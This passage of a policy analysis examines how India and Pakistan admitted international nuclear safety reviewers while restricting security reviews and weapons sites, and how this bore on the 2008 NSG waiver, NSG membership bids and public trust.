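| Rajasthan 1–2 (unit 1 shut since 2004) | Yes, October 2009 | Yes; unit 2 in 2019 | No |
| Rajasthan 3–4 | Yes, March 2010 | Yes; 2019 | Yes; 2012, follow-up 2014 |
| Rajasthan 5–6 | Yes, October 2009 | Yes | No |
| Rajasthan 7–8 | Yes, December 2019 | Due before start-up | No |
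| Madras 1–2 | No | Yes | No |
| Narora 1–2 | Yes, December 2014 | Yes | No |
| Kakrapar 1–2 | Yes, December 2010 | Yes; 2022 | No |
| Kakrapar 3–4 | Yes, September 2017 | Due before start-up | No |
| Kaiga 1–4 | No | Yes | No |
| Kudankulam 1–2 | Yes, October 2009 | Yes | No |
| Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor | No | Not reported | No |

The evidence that WANO teams have entered the unsafeguarded stations is good but not detailed. In August 2022 the Government of India reported that WANO had completed its first round of reviews at all operating plants, and the same document lists the eight unsafeguarded reactors as operating. WANO's 2010 worldwide announcement had already covered all of these except Kaiga 4, which was not yet in service.

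The dates when new reactors entered service also support this conclusion. NPCIL invited WANO to carry out its first pre-startup review in 2006. Tarapur 3 entered service in August of that year and Kaiga 3 in May 2007, and no other Indian reactor did so until 2010. The review was therefore almost certainly at Tarapur 3 or Kaiga 3, neither of which is under safeguards.

WANO does not say which parts of a plant its teams visited. NPCIL could have closed some rooms or chosen the reviewers carefully. Still, a team can hardly review a power station without seeing the control room, the reactor building and the maintenance shops, so engineers from other operators have probably seen more of Kaiga than any safeguards inspector.

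India had reason to treat safety reviewers and safeguards inspectors differently, because only the inspectors could report it for a breach. Its separation plan therefore restricted verification more than it restricted visits by foreigners.

India has been more careful with the IAEA's own safety reviewers. The one known OSART mission to India went to Rajasthan 3 and 4, which had already been under safeguards for more than two and a half years.

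India could have asked for a mission to Kaiga, but the IAEA's safety staff would then have spent three weeks inside a reactor that their safeguards colleagues could not enter, which would have been awkward for both sides. The government avoided the problem, and any discussion of it, by naming a safeguarded plant instead.

### BARC leaves the regulator's remit

From 1983 to 2000, India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) reviewed the safety of major facilities at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), the laboratory that makes plutonium for the country's weapons. According to AERB, the centre's first two research reactors, Apsara and CIRUS, had no structured safety review during design and construction, and a formal committee for their operation dates only from 1962.

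The Belfer Center's *Undermining Nuclear Safety* recounts that on 25 April 2000 R. Chidambaram, the head of India's Department of Atomic Energy, ordered that the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) and its facilities be removed from the supervision of the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board. Internal BARC committees took over in June. According to Business Standard, BARC's own director set up the body that now reviewed the laboratory's safety, the BARC Safety Council, after India's 1998 nuclear tests.

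That August, the government told Parliament that the change was meant to ensure safety in "strategic activities" and that other nuclear-weapon states had similar arrangements (India's Department of Atomic Energy, *Bhabha Atomic Research Centre*, 2000).

The United States and Britain also restrict who may see their weapons sites, but both have safety bodies outside the organisations that run them. Since 1988 the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has advised on the Energy Department's weapons sites and published much of its advice. Britain's civil nuclear regulator licenses the factories that make and maintain British warheads. India could have kept a few security-cleared inspectors from its Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) without admitting any foreigners.

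Frontline, an Indian magazine, said the decision further eroded AERB's independence, since BARC accounts for a major part of the country's nuclear activity. AERB could no longer inspect BARC, yet it depended on BARC for advice. A later agreement between AERB and BARC provides for help with plant design, radiation protection, emergency response and computer security.

Projects can also move from BARC to AERB for review. BARC designed the Advanced Heavy Water Reactor, a power reactor meant to use thorium, and handed its safety review to AERB. Kakodkar, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said this was necessary because a power reactor was in the "public domain". He described the reactor as the first major project of this kind to pass from the "strategic lab" to the regulator.

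### Reviews and treaties with the same limits

An IRRS mission covers only what the host regulator supervises, so neither of the missions to India could assess the safety council at BARC.

In Pakistan, the IAEA limited its 2014 mission to facilities and activities that the Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority (PNRA) regulates, including power plants, research reactors, waste facilities and hospitals. The team wrote in its report that PNRA has full control of "(civilian)" nuclear and radiation safety (brackets in the original). It noticed that the law's stated safety objective did not explicitly cover all civilian facilities. It asked Pakistan to write the IAEA's safety principles more fully into its rules, but did not ask who checked safety on the military side.

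The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only civil nuclear power plants on land and the storage and treatment facilities on the same site that directly serve them. It therefore excludes the Dhruva and Khushab reactors, separate reprocessing plants and the reactors in India's nuclear submarines.

India's report includes the Kaiga reactors. The Country Group that examined the report counted 22 reactors, including the eight outside safeguards. India thus treats those eight as civil plants when it reports on safety, but not as civilian facilities that it must open to safeguards. This is convenient for India, but it is also good for safety. If India had left the eight reactors out of its safety report too, foreign governments would have had no occasion to ask about radiation doses near the Madras station.

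Neither country has joined the separate convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste. The IAEA's *Country Factsheets* still listed India as a non-party in February 2026. If they joined, they would have to report to other governments on the safety of their spent fuel and waste, including much that is kept outside the power stations. This would not open the weapons programmes to review, because the convention exempts military material unless a government chooses to include it.

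### What operating data could give away

Much information about the unsafeguarded reactors is already public. The *India* page of the IAEA's reactor database lists the Kaiga units with the other reactors, and NPCIL supplies the database with figures on electricity production and the reasons for shutdowns. Every quarter NPCIL also sends WANO its plants' performance indicators, which WANO shares with operators worldwide. Pakistan's atomic energy commission belongs to WANO, so in principle its engineers can see how Kaiga is performing.

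Readers can infer little about plutonium from these figures. Tarapur 3, for example, produced 3,720 gigawatt-hours in one year, running at 86 per cent of capacity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Reactors in India*. A reactor of this type turns a little over a quarter of its heat into electricity, so it would have released about 550,000 megawatt-days of heat. In ordinary operation, each tonne of natural uranium gives about 7,000 megawatt-days before the operators remove it. At that rate, Tarapur 3 would have used roughly 80 tonnes that year.

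To make weapon-grade plutonium, the operators would have to remove the fuel at a burnup of about 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne. The reactor could still produce the same amount of electricity, but it would use about 550 tonnes of uranium. Anyone who saw only the electricity figures could not tell whether the reactor was being run this way.

The operators could also remove only a small part of the fuel early. If that fuel produced a tenth of the heat, total fuel use would rise by about 60 per cent. A visitor might attribute the increase to leaking fuel, which operators also remove early.

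The records that could reveal weapons work are those of how many fuel bundles enter and leave the reactor, how long each stays in, and how many are in the storage pool. Shutdown dates help show how long fuel stays in the reactors at Chashma, which have to stop for refuelling, but not in Indian heavy-water reactors, which refuel while running. WANO's standard indicators include unplanned shutdowns, radiation doses and leaking fuel, but not how long fuel stays in the reactor.

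A reviewer of fuel handling at Kaiga would normally want to see the refuelling machine's work schedule and fault record. The information packages that NPCIL prepares for WANO are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether it removes fuel figures from them. NPCIL may not need to remove them, because the International Panel on Fissile Materials classes the plutonium from these reactors as reactor-grade, the product of normal operation, and India has the Dhruva reactor to make weapon-grade plutonium. If NPCIL runs Kaiga as an ordinary power station, a reviewer who sees every fuel record will learn little of military significance.

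Tritium, which can increase the power of some nuclear weapons, forms in a reactor's heavy water whenever the reactor is running. A physicist can estimate production from the published electricity figures, but whether anyone extracts the tritium is sensitive. Reviewers of chemistry and radiation protection have good reason to ask about tritium levels. If the level fell sharply, they would know that the plant had either replaced the water or removed the tritium. But removal also protects workers, and Canada does it at its own reactors, so a reviewer who learned of it would still not know what the tritium was for.

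Environmental monitoring covers civilian and closed facilities together. The regulator, AERB, explains in its *Questions & Answers on National Report of India* that facilities other than power plants also supply data on their radioactive discharges, which count towards the estimated dose to the public at each site. The public near Kalpakkam receives about 15 microsieverts a year, against a limit of 1,000. A combined figure like this can reassure local people without revealing what each facility released. However, the laboratories that collect the samples belong to BARC, so AERB relies on BARC even for off-site measurements.

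### The cost of keeping reviewers out

The weapons-related sites get none of the outside criticism that the power stations get. Foreign reviewers found weak inspection of fire doors at Rajasthan and equipment faults that had persisted for years at Karachi, even though both stations had prepared for months and knew which subjects the reviewers would raise. Dhruva and Khushab probably have similar faults, since their staff come from the same national nuclear establishments and have no foreign visitors to prepare for.

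Dhruva is more than 40 years old and is on the edge of one of the world's largest cities. It is much smaller than a power reactor and holds less radioactive material, so a serious accident there would probably do less harm than one at Tarapur. Reprocessing plants are a greater worry in some respects, because they dissolve spent fuel in acid and can hold large amounts of highly radioactive liquid.

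Some lessons from failures at civilian plants in India and abroad reach the closed sites, because BARC scientists advise AERB and attend the review meetings in Vienna. But BARC does not have to let anyone check whether it has applied those lessons to its own reactors. Pakistan's arrangement is even harder to judge, because PNRA's remit is civilian and Pakistan publishes no equivalent safety reports on Khushab.

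Secrecy is a good reason to keep foreign engineers out of a weapons laboratory, because the layout of a building or the size of a tank might reveal how much plutonium the laboratory can process. It is a much weaker reason to keep out the country's own independent inspectors, who could obtain clearance and write secret reports. India had such an arrangement at BARC for 17 years, and the government gave Parliament no indication in 2000 that AERB had leaked anything.

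### Fail-safe reviews of the arsenals

Some former officials and experts have proposed a form of independent review for the weapons themselves, called a nuclear fail-safe review. It looks for weaknesses that could lead to unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use. Indian and American participants discussed the idea in New Delhi on 4 February 2025, at a workshop hosted by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network and the Centre for Air Power Studies, an Indian research institute. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–India Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) summarises the workshop.

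The model came from the United States, where the Defense Department commissioned a review that ran from 1990 to 1992 and Congress ordered another in 2021. The reviewers are experts and former officials who do not run the arsenal day to day. They examine how the armed forces select and supervise personnel, how the weapons laboratories work, where components come from, and whether an intruder could interfere with communications or command systems. They do not judge how many weapons the country should have or when it should use them.

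Like a peer review, the method is meant to catch faults that people stop noticing when they work with a system every day, but it involves no foreigners. The workshop's participants stressed that a government could hold such a review without a treaty, negotiations or verification, and need not share the results with anyone. The United States has declassified the report of its first review, but the findings of the second remain secret.

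Indian participants generally accepted the value of independent reviews but argued that India's arsenal carried fewer day-to-day risks than the American one. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so it can keep its forces on low alert and store warheads apart from their missiles. The participants also thought that differences in technology should affect how often India held reviews and what they covered.

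The argument about low alert is reasonable while warheads are in storage, because a stored warhead cannot go off on a missile launched by mistake. But the risk changes when the armed forces assemble and move their weapons in a crisis, and submarines on patrol need missiles that are ready to fire. A review would be most useful if it examined those conditions as well as ordinary peacetime.

The workshop did not commit India's government to anything. Even if India and Pakistan both held fail-safe reviews, the reviews would cover the use of weapons and leave out most of the reactor safety problem. A team studying how a launch order could be misused would have no particular reason to inspect the cooling pumps at Dhruva or the fire doors at Khushab.

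## Did India and Pakistan also keep out reviews of nuclear security?

For decades, India and Pakistan let foreign engineers examine their safety equipment and procedures but hosted no international review of their nuclear security, which includes guards, barriers and alarms. The IAEA completed its first security review in Pakistan in October 2026. Neither India nor the IAEA has announced one in India.

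### Why a security review gives away more

A security team's findings are a risk from the day the team writes them down, because a gap in a fence becomes more dangerous once an attacker has read about it and stays dangerous until someone closes it. Describing a worn pipe in a report doesn't make it more likely to burst, so a safety team can leave its findings with a plant for 18 months and then come back to check progress.

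Much of the work is comparing how quickly attackers and guards can reach a target. Suppose attackers need nine minutes to get from the fence to a pump room, an alarm sounds as they cross the fence, and the guards need seven minutes to reach the same room. The guards arrive with two minutes to spare. Now suppose a reviewer discovers that a badly placed camera delays the alarm by three minutes, so the guards would arrive a minute late. Anyone who read even a one-line summary of that finding would know where to climb the fence.

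The documents behind such calculations are just as sensitive. The "design basis threat" is the official description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons and any help from inside. An attacker who read it could bring more people than the plant is required to defend against. The operator's list of "vital areas", where damage could release radioactive material, would show an attacker what to target. Security reviewers consider both, according to *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2016).

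Security reviewers also ask how the operator checks that its own staff are trustworthy. India has had reason to worry about this. In November 2009 someone put heavy water containing tritium into a drinking-water cooler at the Kaiga power station, and dozens of workers ingested it. Officials blamed an insider. In October 2014 a paramilitary guard at Kalpakkam, the site of the Madras station, shot three colleagues dead. At Kaiga, a safety reviewer would want to know how large the radiation doses were and how quickly the station detected them, while a security reviewer would ask who could carry heavy water to a cooler unnoticed. The answer to the security reviewer's question might help someone do it again.

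A nuclear-armed state has a further reason for caution, because its civilian and military sites may share guards or methods. In Pakistan, the military-led Strategic Plans Division manages the nuclear arsenal and has its own security force. A visitor who learned at a power station how that force vets recruits, or how fast it expects to respond, might learn something about the weapons sites too. The risk of attack is real, since militants fought their way into Pakistan's army headquarters in 2009 and a naval air base in Karachi in 2011. Pakistani officers have also long suspected that the United States might try to seize their weapons in a crisis, which makes them wary of showing foreigners how they guard anything nuclear.

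### How an IPPAS mission works

The IAEA set up its security review, the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), in 1995, after a series of nuclear smuggling cases. The first missions went to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996, and the hundredth took place in Zambia in 2023. More than 60 countries have hosted a mission, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025).

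The host chooses from five modules, which cover national regulation, nuclear facilities, transport, radioactive material such as hospital sources, and computer security. The IAEA has been developing a sixth, on accounting for nuclear material. The choice largely determines how much the reviewers see. In the national module, they study laws, licensing and the coordination between police, customs and intelligence agencies. In the facility module, they examine how a particular site detects intruders, slows them down and stops them, including the guards' weapons, transport and communications. A government that wants a mission but is nervous about letting reviewers examine its guards can ask for the national module and leave out the facility module.

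After a formal request, the IAEA holds a preparatory meeting, gathers information and selects a team. Five to nine experts then spend about two weeks in the country and present a draft report at an exit meeting. The government comments on the draft before the report is final. The whole process can take a year and a half from the first planning to the final report.

The IAEA classes the whole of an IPPAS report as "highly sensitive", its highest level of confidentiality, and only the host can release any of it. OSART reports, by contrast, become unrestricted unless the host objects. Nilsson and colleagues found that the press release after an IPPAS mission usually gave the dates and the team leader's name but no findings.

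Any further detail tends to be vague. NEI Magazine reported that after a mission to Bangladesh, the team noted the agencies' "strong commitment and openness" and said that parts of the regulatory framework were in the early stages of implementation. These remarks don't show whether an intruder could get into a nuclear site.

Some of this secrecy is unnecessary. Nilsson and colleagues point out that information about national laws and procedures is mostly not confidential. By 2016 the Netherlands, Hungary and Canada had each published the results of that part of their reviews. Nilsson and colleagues also worried about the reviewers, because they found no clear criteria for selecting experts and no system for certifying them, even though a host may show these experts its guards' plans.

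Secrecy also slows learning between countries. Since 2016 the IAEA has kept a database of good practices from IPPAS missions, which now has more than 500 entries. The agency adds an entry only with the host's permission, and only government-designated contacts can read it. It spreads good ideas, but a plant cannot use it to find out that a plant in another country has the same faulty camera.

### Cooperation without reviewers

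India and Pakistan cooperated on nuclear security for years without such a mission, starting with treaties. Pakistan joined the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material in September 2000, according to the IAEA, and India followed in 2002. The original convention mainly protects material in international transport. An amendment agreed in 2005 also requires members to protect their nuclear plants against sabotage and to protect civilian nuclear material within their own borders. India accepted it in 2007 and Pakistan in 2016, shortly before it took effect that May.

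Neither the convention nor the amendment provides for inspections, and the amendment excludes military material and the facilities that contain it. A member has to pass laws, tell the IAEA about them and run a protection system, but it judges for itself whether the system works.

Both countries also took part in all four Nuclear Security Summits, which the United States started in order to keep weapons-usable material away from terrorists. At these summits, held from 2010 to 2016, governments made voluntary promises. In The Hague in 2014, 35 governments signed a joint statement on strengthening nuclear security, which included a promise to host peer reviews periodically. India and Pakistan did not sign. India joined the statement in 2016 and announced that it would hold a workshop on IPPAS with IAEA experts.

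Training centres were an easier commitment. At the first summit, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the Global Centre for Nuclear Energy Partnership, which India built in Haryana, near Delhi. Its school of nuclear security also teaches foreign students. Pakistan set up its own centre in 2012–13 with IAEA help, according to *Pakistan*, an opinion article by a Pakistani academic (Jaspal, 2026). In November 2026, Islamabad hosted the annual meeting of the IAEA's network of such centres, with participants from 49 member states (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan reaffirms commitment to global nuclear security cooperation*, 2026).

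A training centre suits a secretive state because visitors can practise on the same kinds of sensors and barriers used at a power station without learning where the station's own are installed. The host also decides what visitors see.

Pakistan accepted American help on similar terms. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million to help Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons and material, with equipment including helicopters and night-vision goggles. Pakistan would not let the Americans see how or where it used much of this aid, although a donor would normally expect to check.

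The head of the IAEA's nuclear security division toured Pakistan's civilian nuclear power station in Karachi some years before the IPPAS mission and described the government's security measures as consistent with IAEA recommendations, according to ARY News' *IAEA lauds Pakistan's nuclear security measures*. But a team that spends two weeks comparing security arrangements with written guidance is much more likely to find problems than one senior official on a courtesy tour with his hosts.

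### Pakistan's first IPPAS mission

For at least two years, Pakistan prepared for the mission. From 10 to 12 September 2024, the Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority (PNRA) held a workshop in Islamabad on how to host one. An IAEA official led the visiting instructors, who included experts from Lithuania and Britain. The 26 participants came from PNRA, the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC), the foreign ministry and the Strategic Plans Division, according to PNRA's *National Workshop on International Physical Protection Advisory Services (IPPAS)*. At the time, the government planned to host the mission in 2025 or 2026.

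The most telling detail is that the Strategic Plans Division, which looks after the warheads, attended the workshop. A regulator can invite safety reviewers to a power station with little input from the division, but a security review is hard to imagine without its consent. Its decision to send staff suggests that it wanted to influence the terms of a review, or at least to understand them.

Pakistani experts also served on an IPPAS mission to China in 2026, before Pakistan hosted one, according to APP's *Pakistan reaffirms commitment to nuclear safety, security at IAEA Board of Governors*. They could therefore tell colleagues at home what reviewers ask and what a host can reasonably decline to show. In late July, PNRA ran a five-day course on inspecting computer security at nuclear facilities, again with IAEA help (APP's *Pakistan, IAEA conclude training on computer security inspections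 for nuclear facilities*).

The mission ended on 9 October 2026, according to Radio Pakistan's *IAEA completes IPPAS mission in Pakistan* (2026). If it lasted the usual two weeks, it began in late September. PNRA hosted it, working with PAEC and other national organisations. The broadcaster described the team only as international experts. They reviewed the laws and regulations on nuclear security and visited one named site, the decommissioning project at the first Karachi reactor.

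That reactor's last fuel had been cooling for five years, so a saboteur could do less harm there than at an operating reactor, and it was due for dismantling anyway. Radio Pakistan did not mention a visit to any of the country's working power reactors. Like India in 2012, Pakistan opened a real site to reviewers, but one that was easy to show them. India had sent the IAEA's safety team to a fairly new pair of reactors rather than its oldest.

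Visiting only one site is defensible. Nilsson and colleagues recommend that IPPAS concentrate on the national system and visit plants as examples of how the rules work in practice, leaving detailed checks of each plant to the national authorities. Still, a working reactor would have been a better example, because it has more staff coming and going, more vital equipment, and an operator who loses money whenever a security measure delays work.

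The review excluded weapons sites by design, so Pakistan did not need to negotiate a special exemption for the Khushab reactors or its warhead stores. The amended convention that IPPAS teams use as a benchmark excludes military facilities, and PNRA, the host, regulates only civilian ones.

The IAEA found Pakistan's physical protection regime "robust", according to an EFE news agency report in ABC Color, *El OIEA evalúa por primera vez la seguridad nuclear de Pakistán* (2026). According to the headline, the agency also asked Pakistan to strengthen the regime. Radio Pakistan, the state broadcaster, listed no recommendations. It reported that the team thanked Pakistan for its cooperation and transparency, and that PNRA's chairman said the mission reflected "rigorous regulatory oversight". The head of the IAEA's safety and security department welcomed Pakistan's commitment to enhancing the "regulatory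 and operational aspects" of its regime. The team therefore probably had advice on both the rules and how people apply them, and Pakistan decides whether to release it.

The experts' description "robust" deserves some trust, because they had seen documents that outsiders never will. But they had only about two weeks, and IAEA teams are usually polite in public. The 2004 safety team at Chashma also praised its hosts, and outsiders know of its harsher findings only because the IAEA published its main conclusions. Pakistan could settle some of the doubt by publishing the part of the report on national regulation, as the Netherlands, Hungary and Canada did with theirs.

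The review also has little bearing on Pakistan's most notorious security failure. A. Q. Khan, the head of the country's main enrichment laboratory, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea before he confessed in 2004. Khan was an insider in the military programme, which an IPPAS team would not have visited. Jaspal writes that international organisations appreciate Pakistan's record because there is no recorded case of trafficking in nuclear material. This leaves out Khan, though the statement may be defensible if read narrowly, because he traded mostly in equipment and designs.

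### India's position and the Kudankulam infection

India has said little publicly about why it has not invited an IPPAS mission. At the summits, its ministers stressed that nuclear security was primarily a national responsibility, to be met through national laws, a national regulator and trained guards. The amended convention supports this position, since it places responsibility for physical protection entirely on the state concerned.

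Every other member is also responsible for its own nuclear security. France, Britain and the United States had all hosted IPPAS missions by 2016 without handing over responsibility for their guards. The reviewers visit by invitation and give advice. India accepts this reasoning for safety, which is also a national responsibility, and it accepted it for security, at least formally, when it joined the peer review initiative in 2016.

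In 2014 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation, ranked the 25 countries with weapons-usable nuclear material by how well they secured it. India came 23rd, one place behind Pakistan. The index relied on laws, commitments and published information, so a country's score depended partly on how much its government disclosed. India may well guard its material better than its ranking suggested. If so, an IPPAS mission would have been a good way to show this to other governments, even if most of the report stayed secret.

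The best-known test of India's position was a cyberattack on the Nuclear Power Corporation of India Limited (NPCIL). On 4 September 2019 the Indian government's computer emergency team told NPCIL that it had found malicious software on one of the company's systems. The public learned of this at the end of October, after a sample of the program appeared on a website where researchers share such files. The sample contained login details for the Kudankulam power station's network, which suggests that the attackers had been inside that network before they built the program. Researchers identified it as a version of Dtrack, a spying tool they linked to North Korean hackers.

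On 29 October an official at the station called the reports false and said that a cyberattack on its control system was not possible. The next day NPCIL confirmed the infection. It said that the affected computer belonged to a user on an administrative network, which was connected to the internet but separate from the reactor control systems, and that those systems were unaffected.

NPCIL's explanation was probably correct as far as it went, and no evidence has emerged that the attackers reached the reactor controls. Pukhraj Singh, a former government cyber analyst who said he had alerted the authorities in early September, argued that the intruders had gained high-level access to the administrative network. That would be serious even if the controls were safe, because an administrative network may hold staff records, suppliers' details and maintenance plans that would help someone prepare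 a physical attack or find an employee to bribe. Isolating control systems from the internet also does not always protect them. The Stuxnet program damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010 even though the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet. Somebody most likely carried it in on a memory stick.

The IPPAS computer security module is meant for this kind of problem. Reviewers would ask what someone who controls an office computer could reach, who may carry files between networks, and how soon the station's spokesman learns of an intrusion. India's authorities can ask the same questions and probably did. But the public knew nothing for eight weeks, and then a station official denied an infection that the company had known about since September. After that, outsiders had little reason to trust an internal investigation.

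There is still a fair argument for India's caution. Hackers were already trying to collect information about Kudankulam, and they could have tried to steal a foreign team's list of weak points from computers in Mumbai or Vienna. The IAEA restricts access to these reports but cannot guarantee that none will be stolen. A review of national regulation carries less risk because it needs much less secret detail, but India has not announced one of those either.

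### Did open safety depend on closed security?

An IAEA team first examined a mishap at the old Karachi reactor in 1989, and the agency's security reviewers came to the same site 37 years later. Until then, it would have been reasonable to conclude that Pakistan could admit safety reviewers only because it kept security out of their reviews. India's record still fits that explanation.

Pakistan's mission shows that the separation was a choice and could be relaxed. Other nuclear-armed states had relaxed it much earlier. The IAEA notes that an IPPAS team in the United States visited an experimental reactor facility at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs components for American nuclear weapons. If reviewers can work at a weapons laboratory without learning its secrets, they should be able to do the same at a power station such as Chashma or Kaiga.

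Security reviews do seem to need stricter terms than safety reviews. After two years of preparation that involved the managers of its arsenal, Pakistan opened its regulations and at least one closed reactor to a small team. It keeps control of the report. So far, outsiders have learned less about Pakistan's guards from the 2026 security mission than they learned about Chashma from the 2004 safety mission. Neither country has opened its weapons sites to safety or security reviewers.

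Keeping safety and security reviews separate also had a practical advantage. If OSART and WANO teams had insisted on inspecting the guards in the 1990s, India and Pakistan might well have refused them, and their power stations would have gone without foreign criticism. A leak from a security review could still make a government suspicious of every foreign visitor. But as long as the missions have different teams and rules, Pakistan could stop one kind without giving up the other.

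## Did the reviews win the trust of suppliers, the public and each other?

Indian officials hoped that the IAEA's 2012 visit to Rajasthan would reassure a public frightened by Fukushima, and Pakistan presented its 2026 security mission as evidence of its openness. Both governments also wanted to buy uranium and reactors from foreign companies. Each had reason to worry about what the other might do to its nuclear plants in a war.

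### The 2008 waiver

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, exempted India from its ban on nuclear sales to states without full-scope safeguards. Members could then sell India reactors, fuel and equipment, but only for plants under IAEA safeguards, which excluded Kaiga and Madras.

*Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists the Indian commitments on which the group's members based their decision. India had agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, negotiate a safeguards agreement and sign an additional protocol. It would also withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from countries that lacked it, control its nuclear exports, follow the group's guidelines and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The list does not include reactor safety, and the text mentions neither the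 IAEA's safety missions nor WANO.

The negotiators in Vienna argued mainly about nuclear tests. A first meeting in August had failed, and the second day of the September meeting ended at 2.30 in the morning without a decision. According to Pacific Forum (2019), an American research institute, the main remaining dispute was whether all cooperation should end automatically if India tested another weapon. Switzerland and New Zealand had accepted the revised text by then, but Austria and Ireland were still holding out, reportedly with Chinese encouragement. India's foreign minister had tried to reassure the doubters. *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee, 2008) put first a commitment to the elimination of nuclear weapons. The final text contains no automatic cut-off, but the group will meet and consult if a member thinks circumstances require it.

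The United States wrote the draft waiver, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) confirms. The group decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked it. Hibbs (2016), in *Club Rules*, attributes the members' agreement to strong American pressure. Robert Joseph, a senior State Department official, had earlier defended the policy to the US Senate by citing India's non-proliferation promises and its vote against Iran on the IAEA's governing board.

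Pakistan's experience also suggests that safety reviews mattered little. Pakistan had hosted an OSART mission at Chashma in 2004, and the IAEA had published the team's blunt conclusions. India had not hosted one by September 2008. WANO had reviewed Indian stations, but suppliers' governments could read the results only if India shared them. On openness about safety, Pakistan had the better claim to a waiver, but only India got one. India had an American sponsor and a much larger market, while Pakistan's reputation was still damaged by A. Q. Khan's sales of centrifuge technology.

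Safety may still have mattered as a minimum condition. A government would have found it hard to defend selling reactors to a country that had recently had a nuclear disaster. India had not had one, but foreign reviewers could claim only a small share of the credit for that.

The companies that build reactors worried mainly about who would pay for an accident. In 2010 India passed a liability law that let the operator of a damaged plant claim money from a supplier of defective equipment. A good peer review did not remove that risk, because even a well-run plant can have an accident. A few months after the law passed, the Congressional Research Service reported that India had signed numerous cooperation agreements since the waiver, but that American companies had not begun nuclear trade with it and might be reluctant to do so. India has since imported uranium from several countries, but the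 only foreign reactors it has built are Russian ones at Kudankulam. The SHANTI Act of 2025 largely removed the suppliers' liability.

*Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years* (Dutta, 2026) attributes some uranium exporters' continued caution to India's position outside the NPT, which safety missions could not change. Australia signed a nuclear agreement with India in 2014 but agreed to sell it uranium only in July 2026.

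### The bids for membership

The waiver let members of the suppliers' group sell to India, but it did not make India a member with a say in the group's rules. India applied to join in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a few days later. The members discussed both applications in Seoul that June but decided on neither. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that the 2019 meeting in Kazakhstan also reached no decision, with China still objecting to considering India's application on its own. The members' public statement that year included much the same sentence about states outside the NPT as each annual statement since 2016.

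Neither India nor Pakistan has been able to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members still had no consensus in late 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*. In January 2026, Parekh wrote in *India's Quest for Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* that China and some European states continued to oppose India's admission. India was still gathering support that June, when Slovakia promised a "constructive approach" to its membership during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi (The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*).

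Pakistan has emphasised safety more in its campaign to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In *Pakistan applies for the membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* (2016), its Ministry of Foreign Affairs states that the country has brought safety and security "at par with international standards", but cites no OSART, WANO or IRRS review as evidence. Three weeks later, a senior diplomat told ambassadors in Islamabad that Pakistan's commitment to safety and security was one of the grounds for admitting it, according to the Press Information Department's *NSG Envoys in Islamabad Briefed on Pakistan’s Membership Application* (2016). Naqvi's *The Case for Pakistan* comes closer to mentioning the reviews, citing four decades of safe operation and the nuclear regulator's close work with the IAEA.

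Pakistan did not publicly link its 2026 security mission to its application either. Radio Pakistan quoted the regulator's chairman as offering the country's expertise to the rest of the world. Two weeks later, a Pakistani diplomat asked the UN General Assembly for non-discriminatory access to nuclear technology. Radio Pakistan's report of the request, *Pakistan stresses equitable access to nuclear technology* (2026), does not mention the mission, which the diplomat could have cited in support.

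India has based its case for joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group mainly on its non-proliferation record and its need for clean electricity. After the group's Seoul meeting, India's foreign ministry argued that admission would have helped the country carry out the Paris climate agreement.

It makes sense that neither country has made much use of its reviews. When a state applies, the suppliers consider factors such as its ability to supply nuclear goods, its export controls and its adherence to the NPT or an equivalent treaty, but not how well it runs its reactors. Argentina's ambassador, speaking for the group's chair in May 2026, described the group as an association that works against the spread of nuclear weapons through export controls (Tropepi (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*).

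India has an influential supporter in Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, who once chaired the suppliers' group. In Firstpost's *IAEA chief lauds India’s cancer care, wants country in NSG* (2025), Grossi recalled that "we got very close" to admitting India and blamed the failure on "the multilateral dynamics at the time". He argued that the group should include countries with large nuclear projects and a commitment to responsible trade. His agency had sent the reviewers to Rajasthan, but he did not use their findings to argue for India's membership. Six months later he also praised Pakistan's nuclear power programme, but Dawn's *IAEA praises Pakistan’s peaceful nuclear programme* (2025) does not report any support from him for Pakistan's membership.

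Pakistan has needed the approval of the Nuclear Suppliers Group less than India has, because China kept selling it reactors. China justified the sales at Chashma partly by citing an agreement it made before joining the group in 2004. Other members disputed this but could not stop the sales.

### Protests at Kudankulam and Jaitapur

The IAEA team arrived in Rajasthan at the end of October 2012, more than a year into India's largest anti-nuclear protest. At Kudankulam, on the southern tip of India, fishing villages were trying to stop the first of two large Russian reactors from starting. On 10 September, police had used tear gas and batons against a crowd near the plant and shot dead a fisherman at a related protest along the coast. They had also opened sedition cases against thousands of people.

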